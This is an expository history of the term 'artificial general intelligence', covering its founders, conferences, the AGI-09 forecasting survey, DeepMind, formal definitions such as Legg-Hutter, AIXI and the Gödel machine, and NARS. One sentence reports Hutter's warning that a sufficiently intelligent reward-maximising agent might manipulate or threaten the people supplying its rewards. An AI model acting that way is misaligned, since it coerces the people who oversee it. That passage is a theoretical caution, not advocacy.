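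Voss's dog-like machine shows how AGI differs from human-level AI. He explicitly applied the idea of general intelligence to animals, and planned to build a system with roughly animal-level abilities before attempting language or formal logic. He also thought that making a system general would limit how well it did any single task. If Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn languages, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, he wrote, it would not have become chess champion.

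Other researchers were less careful about the distinction. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), published in the mainstream *AI Magazine*, combined the two, though its title makes sense only if AGI can also exist at levels other than human.

### Goertzel's objections to his own term

Goertzel never much liked the name he spread, and has objected to all three of its words. He thought "artificial" suggested an artifice or tool, but he hoped to build agents with purposes of their own. He also saw no sharp line between the artificial and the natural, since people and machines are both part of nature. He much preferred "synthetic intelligence", the term his friend Joscha Bach favored, but it did not catch on.

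His objection to "general" is more serious. No real system can be good at every kind of problem, because it has limited time and memory. AIXI, a mathematical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, comes closest to complete generality, but it would need infinite computing power. Goertzel responded by treating generality as a matter of degree. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much generality is enough for "AGI", and people have argued about that ever since.

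Goertzel thought that nobody had a clear idea of what "intelligence" meant outside abstract mathematics. Legg and Hutter had collected some 70 definitions of it. He still defended the name on practical grounds, because everyone knew what AI was and technical people understood "AGI" at once.

### From Webmind to Memphis

Most of the group that chose the name came from Webmind, a failed company. Legg and Wang had worked there for Goertzel, and Pennachin had been its vice-president for research and development. After Webmind closed, Goertzel and Pennachin ran two smaller firms, Novamente and Biomind. Voss had his own company in California. Hutter, a theorist who supervised Legg's doctorate, also contributed to the book.

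The next step was a workshop in Bethesda, near Washington, on 20 and 21 May 2006, organised by the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel gave most of the credit for it to Bruce Klein, who later worked for Novamente. The participants had no agreed definition of AGI and no common approach, but according to Wang, they agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Panels discussed how soon AGI might arrive and how to make sure people developed it responsibly.

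*Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007) contains the workshop's papers. One chapter compared four designs by asking their designers the same list of questions. In the preface, Goertzel wrote that the "AGI Winter" was thawing and that the field had moved noticeably towards practical systems since the earlier book, most of which dated from 2002 and 2003.

The volume offered modest evidence. In one experiment, Novamente learned to play fetch in a simulated world, with partial rewards for partial progress. The experimenters left out most of its other processes so that they could study its reasoning component alone. The result suggested that this component could learn a simple behaviour, but not that the whole design worked, and the case for Novamente's general intelligence depended on its components working together.

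The first full conference, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. The call for papers invited symbolic, neural, evolutionary, robotic and mathematical approaches, as well as any unknown to the organisers (Klein, 2007). More than 130 people attended, over three times as many as at the workshop (AGI-08, 2008). The organisers accepted 49 of 66 submissions, or 74 percent, while large AI conferences usually accepted about a quarter. The high acceptance rate was partly a result of welcoming every approach, but it also made the proceedings easier for outsiders to dismiss.

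The organisers announced the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* that May, and it began publishing in 2009. In 2008 Goertzel and colleagues released some of Novamente's software as the basis of OpenCog, a project that outside programmers could join. The group also set up the Artificial General Intelligence Society, which still exists. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines statements by NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president that AGI has arrived.

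### The same aim under other names

Researchers outside Goertzel's group shared its aim. In 2004 the main American AI association, AAAI, hosted a symposium on achieving human-level intelligence by integrating systems that researchers had built separately. Nicholas Cassimatis, one of its organisers, later contributed a chapter to the AGI workshop volume. His approach let many different algorithms work on a problem through a common set of basic operations, so that each could make up for the others' weaknesses.

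In 2005 DARPA started a programme on "biologically inspired cognitive architectures", seeking designs based on psychology and on what was known about the brain. The programme was short, but Alexei Samsonovich, who had worked on one of the designs and spoken at the AGI workshop, helped to start a series of symposia under the same name and then, from 2010, an annual conference.

Pat Langley and others used a third name, "cognitive systems", for work that returned to the early field's interest in high-level thinking, such as planning, reasoning and understanding language. They started a journal in 2012. Langley and John Laird, one of Soar's designers, had already worked on cognitive architectures for decades without needing a new name for the work.

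The groups overlapped in membership and ideas, so the history of the term AGI covers only part of the revival. The name "AGI" differed mainly in how explicitly it referred to the final goal. This attracted people from outside universities, including futurists who expected machines to surpass humans within their lifetimes. It probably also put off some academics who would have been comfortable at a symposium on cognitive architectures.

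### Money and reputation

Researchers did much of the early AGI work alongside teaching, doctoral study or commercial projects, so their employers paid for it indirectly. The University of Memphis hosted the first conference, which also had sponsors and AAAI's cooperation. Relying on companies made some of the research less open. Voss, for example, left some algorithmic details out of the 2002 essay because they were proprietary, so readers could not fully check the design or build on it.

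Most AI researchers had not accepted the group's outlook, so, according to Wang, it set up its own conferences and journal. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put people on the lunatic fringe, and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes at the subject in 2010. In the workshop volume, Wang and Goertzel replied to eight common objections, including that AGI was impossible, that it was dangerous, that it was too early to work on it, and that it was nothing but hype.

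Another objection was that AI research already included AGI. Voss often heard this from newcomers, who assumed that everyone in AI was working towards general intelligence. He answered that specialised research would probably produce general intelligence eventually, but slowly and inefficiently, because hardly anyone was asking what it required. He was right about what researchers were asking, but his prediction has proved less accurate, since large language models grew out of work on specialised problems such as machine translation and became general faster than any system designed for generality from the start.

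Another objection, and the one with the best evidence behind it, was that special-purpose systems work better than general ones. Voss conceded much of this in his remark about Deep Blue. He replied that builders of specialised systems have to repeat their work for every new domain, whereas builders of a general system would solve the main problems once. This was a good argument for wanting AGI, but it didn't show that anyone in the group knew how to build it.

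### The survey at the 2009 conference

At AGI-09 in Washington in March 2009, Goertzel surveyed participants about their expectations, together with Seth Baum and his own father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 11 of the 21 respondents were in academia, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research.

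The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones. For each one, the participants gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent confident that it would have happened. The median best guesses, which later authors treat as 50 percent estimates, were:

| Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade school exam, for children of about nine | 2030 |
| Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
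| Doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2045 |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 |

The estimates were very uncertain. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives a median year of 2020 for a 10 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-level research would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another expected the school exam to come first, since progress in processing language might be enough to pass it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

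The sample was small and far from neutral. The organisers had planned for at most 150 attendees at AGI-09 (2008), so the 21 respondents may have been only about a seventh of those present. The respondents filled in paper forms that were not anonymous, at a conference that one of the surveyors had helped to found. They had also chosen to attend a meeting about building AGI, which few people would do if they thought AGI was centuries away.

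Later work suggests that this kind of selection matters. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the largest group was 72 participants in an AGI conference. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the AGI group typically gave earlier dates than the others. The AGI group also had a higher response rate, at 64 percent compared with 31 percent of everyone asked.

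Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls. In the first, an online survey by Klein, most of the 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence within fifty years. The second was taken at a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth project, and most of those polled did not work on AGI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent said it would take more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never. The 2006 results hardly support the claim of broad agreement, although the question set a higher standard than some of the 2009 milestones.

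The survey also asked what difference $100 billion a year in funding would make, although typing errors reduced the figure to $1 billion on some forms. Most participants thought the extra money would bring the dates forward by only a few years. Several feared that it would attract people more interested in funding than in research, and some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full journal article, reported that a majority favoured combining several techniques over relying on any one.

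These judgements have held up less well than the dates. Language models could do third-grade schoolwork by the early 2020s, well ahead of the 2030 median, and the companies that built them spent enormous sums on one family of techniques. Current systems still rely mainly on a single trained network, though a supporter of combined designs could point out that they also have search tools, memory and the ability to run code. Money for computing power mattered much more than the participants expected.

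Participants disagreed most about the consequences of AGI. They estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Four of them, a sizeable minority in a group that wanted to build AGI, put the chance above 60 percent in all three cases. Some feared the machine itself, while others feared the people who would control it.

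### Legg, Hassabis and DeepMind

Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, drew on a mathematical measure of intelligence that he had worked out with Hutter. He then moved to University College London to study neuroscience. There he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer who had recently completed a doctorate on memory and imagination, and who also wanted to build machines with general intelligence.

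In August 2010, Hassabis gave a talk on ways of building AGI at a conference in San Francisco. According to an account published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he began to say what he wanted to build, stalled, and then said "AGI". He, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London that year.

Legg came to DeepMind from the AGI community, and the company adopted that community's name and aim but not its designs. Most speakers at the AGI conferences planned to connect many separate components, such as logical reasoning, memory and language. DeepMind relied mainly on neural networks that learned from rewards, and tested them on video games. In 2013 it reported that one learning method, with the same settings, could learn seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. The method was general in that nobody had to rewrite it for each game, but the trained networks were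 not general, because DeepMind trained a new one for every game.

DeepMind's founders thought their work would need far more computing power and more researchers than a university could pay for, and private investors provided the first funding. Google bought the company in January 2014, eleven months before Goertzel's second survey appeared.

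## Attempts to define general intelligence exactly

Before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg worked with Marcus Hutter on a formula that would give any agent, from a fly to a superhuman machine, a single score for intelligence. Other AGI researchers used looser definitions, and disagreed about which problems should count and whether it matters how much computing power a system needs to solve them. Pennachin and Goertzel asked only that each contributor to their 2007 book be clear about the definition behind the work. Wang and Goertzel (2012), in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, still counted the precise definition of AGI among the questions the field had to answer.

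### Complex goals in complex environments

Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", a variant of an older definition from a robotics book, "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions". A chess program has little intelligence by either definition, because its environment consists only of a few kinds of pieces on 64 squares.

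The difficulty is that somebody has to judge what is complex. People find it easy to fetch a cup from a cluttered kitchen and hard to factor a 50-digit number, but for a computer the reverse is true. Someone who judges by what is hard for people will rank a factoring program above a robot that fetches cups, while an engineer may well rank the robot higher. Pennachin and Goertzel accepted that the definition was subjective, and pointed out that our world might seem as predictable as chess to a creature living in ten dimensions.

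### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without relying on a human judge. They started from an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and defined each part of it mathematically.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually change its guess. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to learn from the rewards.

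The agent's score is:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
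- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high one, because no program much shorter than the list of digits can produce them. The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. This also keeps the total weight of the infinitely many environments from exceeding 1.

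Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter thought that an intelligent agent would expect the simple pattern to continue, and that a measure of intelligence should reward this on average.

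*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. The objection seems fair, because the formula assumes that simple explanations are usually true, and whether they are depends on what the world is like.

The formula also looks like the reverse of Goertzel's definition, since it gives complex environments the least weight. Pennachin and Goertzel nevertheless thought the two might be equivalent, given suitable definitions of the terms. An agent that can manage only simple environments may score fairly well, but it would have to handle complex ones too to approach the maximum.

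### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest descriptions are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. Realistic descriptions would be much longer. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
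| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0875 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.0219 |
| Total score | | | 0.25 | 0.284 |

The generalist scores highest. A specialist in C would score only 0.031, much lower than a specialist in A. Legg and Hutter apply roughly this reasoning to Deep Blue. It could only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe, so they rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation.

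However, K depends on which computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. If a language has a built-in command for something, programs that do it will be short.

If another reference machine can describe A in 1 bit and needs the same 3 and 5 bits for B and C, the weight of A rises to 0.5. The specialist then scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.7 × 0.65625, or about 0.459, so the specialist now ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

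### How much the reference machine matters

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, because each machine can run a program that imitates the other, but even a 10-bit decrease in K multiplies an environment's weight by 1,024.

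The choice of machine does little lasting harm to pure prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a method of predicting sequences with weights of this kind. The method makes a limited number of mistakes on any deterministic computable sequence, and switching machines raises that limit only by a constant. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because one bad action can prevent all later learning and reward.

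Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that any program that chooses actions, even one that does nothing, can get almost the maximum Legg-Hutter score on some reference machine. They constructed such a machine by putting most of the weight on an environment that permanently stops rewarding an agent once it departs from that program's behaviour. They called the score "entirely subjective".

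They also proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. So if two agents ever receive different rewards, each must do better than the other in some environment. A reference machine that gives enough weight to an environment where the lower-ranked agent does better can therefore reverse their ranking, even if one agent can learn physics and the other always presses the same button.

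Leike and Hutter agreed that these reference machines were unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but found that the calculation does not converge. Another idea is to allow only machines that an ordinary computer can simulate with a short program, but this requires choosing which computer counts as ordinary.

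In practice, most people would accept a common programming language and distrust one that favoured doing nothing, which would probably make the measure good enough for many purposes. But the measure would then depend on a shared judgement about what is simple, much as Goertzel's definition depends on a judgement about what is complex.

### AIXI

Hutter had first defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, and the measure grew out of that work. He called the agent AIXI. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains, it assumes nothing about its environment except that a computer could simulate it. At each turn, AIXI does the following:

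1. It starts with every computable environment, each with its weight of 2^(−K).
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that this environment would have produced everything observed so far.
3. For each possible action, it calculates the total future reward it can expect under the new weights, assuming that it continues to choose in the same way.
4. It takes the action with the highest total.

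If the first observation is impossible in A and equally likely in B and C, A drops out, and the original weights leave B and C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80 and 20 percent. In this example, pressing left gives a reward of 0.5 in B and 0 in C, while pressing right gives 0.1 in B and 1 in C. If only the next reward matters, the expected reward is 0.40 for left and 0.28 for right, so AIXI presses left. The full calculation includes later rewards, so an action's value also depends on what AIXI would learn from it.

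By construction, AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score for its own reference machine. Hutter also proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. As AIXI gains experience, its predictions of the results of its own behaviour become accurate. Hutter showed that in some narrower classes of environment, including many repeated games and prediction problems, an agent built on the same principle eventually performs as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

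No agent can achieve this in every world. Hutter imagined two worlds in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, going left brings full reward forever and going right brings none; in the other, the reverse is true. An agent that does not know which world it is in may choose wrongly, however intelligent it is.

Hutter did not count this against AIXI, since a single uninformed choice is only one mistake. He claimed, but did not prove, that AIXI's proportion of wrong decisions would fall to zero in every environment that mattered. Laurent Orseau later showed that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in all computable environments.

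Leike and Hutter found much worse cases. With what they called a dogmatic prior, AIXI starts out strongly believing that any departure from some routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings reasonably high reward, AIXI follows it and never learns that this belief is false. For example, if the task is to predict a string of ones and zeros and the routine gets every third digit right, AIXI may keep following it, although tossing a coin would get half of them right on average. They also showed that every agent is Pareto optimal in this setting, including one that acts at random, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

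One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever reference machine it uses, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, will probably lose it a lot of reward.

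### AIXItl

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate this reward. At every turn, it then runs these programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, by a standard based on these justified estimates, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits.

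AIXItl takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps per action, plus an enormous amount of time at the start to search for proofs. Even if *l* is 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ programs to run. At a microsecond each, a single action would take about 40 quadrillion years. AIXItl can also fail if its reference machine is badly chosen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one choice that prevents it from ever acting.

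### Is the rest only a matter of time and space?

Pennachin and Goertzel drew a large conclusion from Hutter's work. If intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, they argued, then anyone who wants to build AGI mainly has to find a way to do this with less time and memory. Hutter similarly wrote of having reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". The argument is roughly:

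1. Intelligence is the maximisation of some quantity by a system that interacts with an environment.
2. With unlimited computing power, AIXI would maximise any such quantity.
3. The real world is computable, so AIXI's one assumption about it is true.
4. The only remaining problem is to get similar results with limited time and memory.

Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged that the conclusion would mean little to anyone who rejected the first premise. They also discussed the physicist Roger Penrose, who rejects the third premise because he thinks general intelligence depends on physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. They very much doubted his view but could not rule it out. The third premise seems reasonably safe, since Legg and Hutter could point out that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense.

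The second premise is the weakest. AIXI maximises the reward it expects under its weights, but the reward it actually gets may be very different. If the weights form a dogmatic prior, no amount of computing power would help. Pennachin and Goertzel mentioned the need for suitable weights only in a footnote, and the results most damaging to this premise came eight years after their chapter.

Someone also has to specify the quantity to maximise. Hutter noted that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because it is hard even to define the driving problem properly. AIXI leaves the specification to whoever provides the rewards. If those are people, Hutter warned, a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward.

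Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would be less useful than it sounds. Chess was always only a question of time and space, since a computer could in principle search every possible game, but programmers still needed decades to beat the world champion. The General Problem Solver failed because of combinatorial explosion, which is also a problem of efficiency. Hutter also suggested that human reasoning may depend on information accumulated through evolution, a process that took an enormous amount of computation. If so, nobody could derive an efficient general intelligence from a short definition.

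The argument is more useful against people who think no program could be generally intelligent, even in principle, because it gives them a specific agent to criticise. But it offered little guidance to anyone building a practical system, and Pennachin and Goertzel found Hutter's work more exciting in theory than in practice.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl always searches for programs in the same wasteful way. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also designed the more practical program-search system OOPS, wanted a machine that could replace its own search method with a better one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes software with three parts. The first is an ordinary problem-solving program, which need not be very good. The second is a set of axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known about the environment, and the goal, including the penalty for computing time. The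 third searches for proofs.

The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites of the software, looking for a proof that making one of them now would lead to more expected reward than leaving the software alone. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every change of this kind is globally optimal, given the axioms and the goal. This follows because the machine has to compare making the change now with leaving its existing software to look for a better one. Suppose that one rewrite would make the machine 10 percent faster but delete the proof searcher, and that the existing software could be expected to find a way to double the machine's speed tomorrow. The machine could not prove that it should accept the smaller improvement, because doing so would give up the larger one.

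The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore some improvements because it cannot prove they are useful. A real one would also miss those it could not prove useful in the time available. This did not worry Schmidhuber, because if there is no proof that a change is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

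That reply is not convincing. Programmers routinely improve software by trying a change and measuring the results, without proof that it will help. Schmidhuber's axioms can include probabilities, so a proof could in principle use test results. But someone would still have to describe the environment formally enough for the machine to prove things about its future rewards, which is close to the problem that kept McCarthy's Advice Taker from working outside simple examples. In 2012, nine years after the first paper, Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink contributed a chapter to Wang and Goertzel's book that was still titled "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation".

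### Wang's definition

Pei Wang thought that theories like Hutter's left out the essential point. In his view, intelligence is the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Pennachin and Goertzel list five conditions that a system has to meet:

1. It has limited computing power and memory.
2. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and all have deadlines.
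3. It makes guesses when it cannot be certain, and can withdraw them later.
4. It accepts any new knowledge that it can represent, even if this conflicts with what it already believes.
5. It reorganises its memory and methods to save time and space, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

A doctor in a busy emergency department works under these conditions. Patients arrive without warning, there is no time to run every test, and a new result may change a diagnosis. AIXI has unlimited computing power and never has to make such compromises, so by Wang's definition it is not intelligent. Pennachin and Goertzel add that on this view even AIXItl, which is finite, would only imitate intelligence through a hugely wasteful search. Wang designed his own reasoning system, NARS, to work under the five conditions.

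Legg and Hutter replied that requiring limited resources in a definition of intelligence was "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the machines built with it unintelligent because they had too much power. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

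They accepted that, on this view, a machine would be highly intelligent even if it only looked up its answers in an impossibly large table that listed a good response to every situation. Wang would disagree, because the machine would never have to adapt.

Legg and Hutter's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". Most people would call a machine intelligent if it could solve any problem they gave it, without first asking how much memory it had. But Wang's definition is a better guide to building an intelligent system, because limits on time and memory may determine the system's whole design. A design that assumes unlimited resources may not become practical when scaled down. Chess masters, for example, rely on familiar patterns rather than a smaller version of a complete search.

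### Efficient intelligence

Pennachin and Goertzel proposed a compromise, keeping "intelligence" for what a system can achieve and using "efficient intelligence" for the ability to achieve it with severely limited resources. By these definitions, AIXI and AIXItl were the most intelligent programs described in their book, but not the most efficiently intelligent.

They illustrated the idea with an imaginary computer IQ test, the CIQ. A program that scores 500 using 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but its intelligence is less efficient because it scores only 0.1 per machine, compared with 100 for the other program.

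Legg and Hutter could have accepted this, since they also thought that AI research should aim for the most intelligence per unit of computation. They objected only to making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. But a simple ratio is not enough. If a thermostat scored 1 on the test and used a millionth of a machine, it would score a million per machine and beat both programs. A sensible measure would need a minimum level of ability, which someone would have to choose. It would also need to specify which resources count, because a system that uses little electricity may need a lot of memory or training data.

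### Goertzel's 2010 measure

At the 2010 AGI conference, Goertzel presented his own version of the Legg-Hutter formula. If one leaves out the time allowed for each goal, it is:

> Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g), with the sum running over environments μ and goals g

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal there. Goertzel called the result pragmatic general intelligence. Legg and Hutter had built each goal into its environment through the rewards, but Goertzel weighted goals separately. He also allowed weights that were not based on program length. Someone interested in household robots could give a high weight to kitchens and almost none to abstract number puzzles, even if the puzzles had much shorter descriptions.

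Goertzel added a version that accounts for computing resources, which makes the idea of efficient intelligence more exact. He also proposed a separate measure of breadth, which is low if an agent's success comes from one kind of situation and rises as it succeeds in more kinds. This improves on a single score, which cannot distinguish an agent that is excellent at a few things from one that is mediocre at many.

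The new weights were still subjective. In the earlier example, a user who gave A, B and C weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would score the specialist at 0.1 and the generalist at 0.7. A user who gave A a weight of 0.9 and split the rest between B and C would score the specialist at 0.9 and the generalist at 0.7. But users would at least have to state their weights, whereas the weights implied by a reference machine can stay hidden.

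Goertzel did not claim to have solved this problem. In a later paper, *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe described the dependence on "who is defining the complexity measure" as a weakness of the whole approach. They wrote that the choice of measure matters less for extremely large problems, but that real problems are of medium size. They also suggested that much of intelligence may consist in finding the right language for describing the world, which a formula that starts with a fixed language would leave out.

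### Why no finite system is fully general

Goertzel objected to the word "general" because no real system has the resources to be good at everything. This applies to people too, who reason much better about three dimensions than they would about seventeen. Goertzel and Monroe therefore called a totally general intelligence "a fiction", though perhaps a useful one in mathematics.

A better-known version of this objection uses the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if all possible problems are weighted equally, no search method does better on average than any other. Legg and Hutter answered that their measure gives environments unequal weights. This is correct, but it means an agent can be generally intelligent only relative to some set of weights, which again raises the question of who chooses them.

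Unlimited computing power would not let an agent succeed in every environment either. Hutter described environments in which only one action earns a reward. If that action is an arbitrary 20-digit binary code, there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and any agent without clues, including AIXI, may have to try nearly all of them.

The objection rules out a machine that can do everything, but few AGI researchers were proposing one. Wang and Goertzel wrote that general intelligence should apply to various environments, "though not necessarily all possible" ones, and that its solutions need not always be correct or the best available. People meet this standard even though they would cope very badly in seventeen dimensions.

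## The 2007 survey: eight approaches and no success yet

The contributors to the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* proposed very different designs for a general system on real computers. In the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel sorted these designs and some earlier ones into eight approaches and reported that none had "yet proved itself successful". Most of the projects were at an early stage of engineering, and some existed only on paper.

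### The eight approaches

| Approach | Example | Pennachin and Goertzel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Cyc | Its knowledge might help a future AGI, but it only scratches the surface of what a mind needs |
| Symbolic, with uncertainty | NARS | A new kind of uncertain logic with unusually explicit AGI ambitions |
| Neural networks | Stephen Grossberg's models of brain regions | Possible building blocks, but not yet a whole mind |
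| Evolutionary | John Holland's classifier systems | Severe performance problems, which later work seemed to have partly solved |
| Artificial life | Network Tierra | Stalled at simple multicellular creatures |
| Program search | OOPS | Impressive on small problems, but a very long way from human scale |
| Embedded | None named | None given |
| Integrative | Novamente | An excellent chance of success, in the opinion of its builders |

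Pennachin and Goertzel did not say which systems they considered "embedded". Rodney Brooks's robots would fit, but Pennachin and Goertzel mentioned them elsewhere. The categories also overlap, because some describe what a program consists of and others describe how its makers develop it. Hugo de Garis, for example, planned to use evolution to produce specialised neural circuits and then join them into a mind.

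The 2007 survey also grouped the designs by how much they drew on the human brain and mind, which is more informative. Grossberg modelled the brain. Novamente drew on both the brain and the mind, NARS drew mostly on the mind, and OOPS drew very little on either.

Pennachin and Goertzel judged older projects largely by whether they could learn and act on their own. The General Problem Solver did not learn. They thought Soar had "retreated" from human-level AI into experiments on limited domains. They found ACT-R closer in spirit to newer AGI designs because it used probabilities, but noted that many people doubted it could support large-scale creative thinking. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect each other's probabilities, worked well where people could supply a good model, but learning such a model from data was very difficult.

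These verdicts are brief and come with little evidence. The one on Soar also leaves out chunking, which is how Soar does learn. But none of these systems had become general, and people still had to prepare each one for new kinds of work.

Artificial life researchers hoped to evolve minds instead of designing them. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, small programs copied themselves inside a computer. Those that copied themselves more successfully became more common, without anyone scoring them. Eventually the programs copied so efficiently that the population settled into a stable state. Ray then spread the system over a network of computers, where programs with several specialised parts appeared but did not become much more complex. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that artificial life was still "a dream and a vision" as a route to AGI.

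### NARS: reasoning from limited evidence

Because Wang's NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, has to work with limited knowledge, it stores two numbers with each statement. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defined them as follows:

> frequency = positive evidence / all evidence
>
> confidence = all evidence / (all evidence + k)

Here k is a constant, normally 1, that sets how much future evidence to allow for. If NARS has records of five ravens, four of them black, the statement "ravens are black" has a frequency of 4/5 (0.8) and a confidence of 5/6 (about 0.83). *NARS as an AGI* explains that a raven of another colour counts against the statement and that things that are not ravens are irrelevant.

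The confidence measures how stable the frequency is. One more raven would change the frequency to 5/6 if it were black and to 4/6 if it were not. The gap between these values is 1/6, and the confidence is 1 minus the gap. The frequency is 1 after either one black raven or 10,000 black ravens, but the confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9999.

NARS can also combine statements. Suppose it has a second statement, that a bird called Grip is a raven, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It can deduce that Grip is black. In the 2001 version, the rule for deduction is:

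> f = f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)
>
> c = c₁c₂ × (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

The expression in brackets is 0.8 + 1 − 0.8, which is 1. The conclusion therefore has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.83 × 0.9, or 0.75. This confidence is lower than that of either premise, and is the same as NARS assigns to a statement based on three direct observations.

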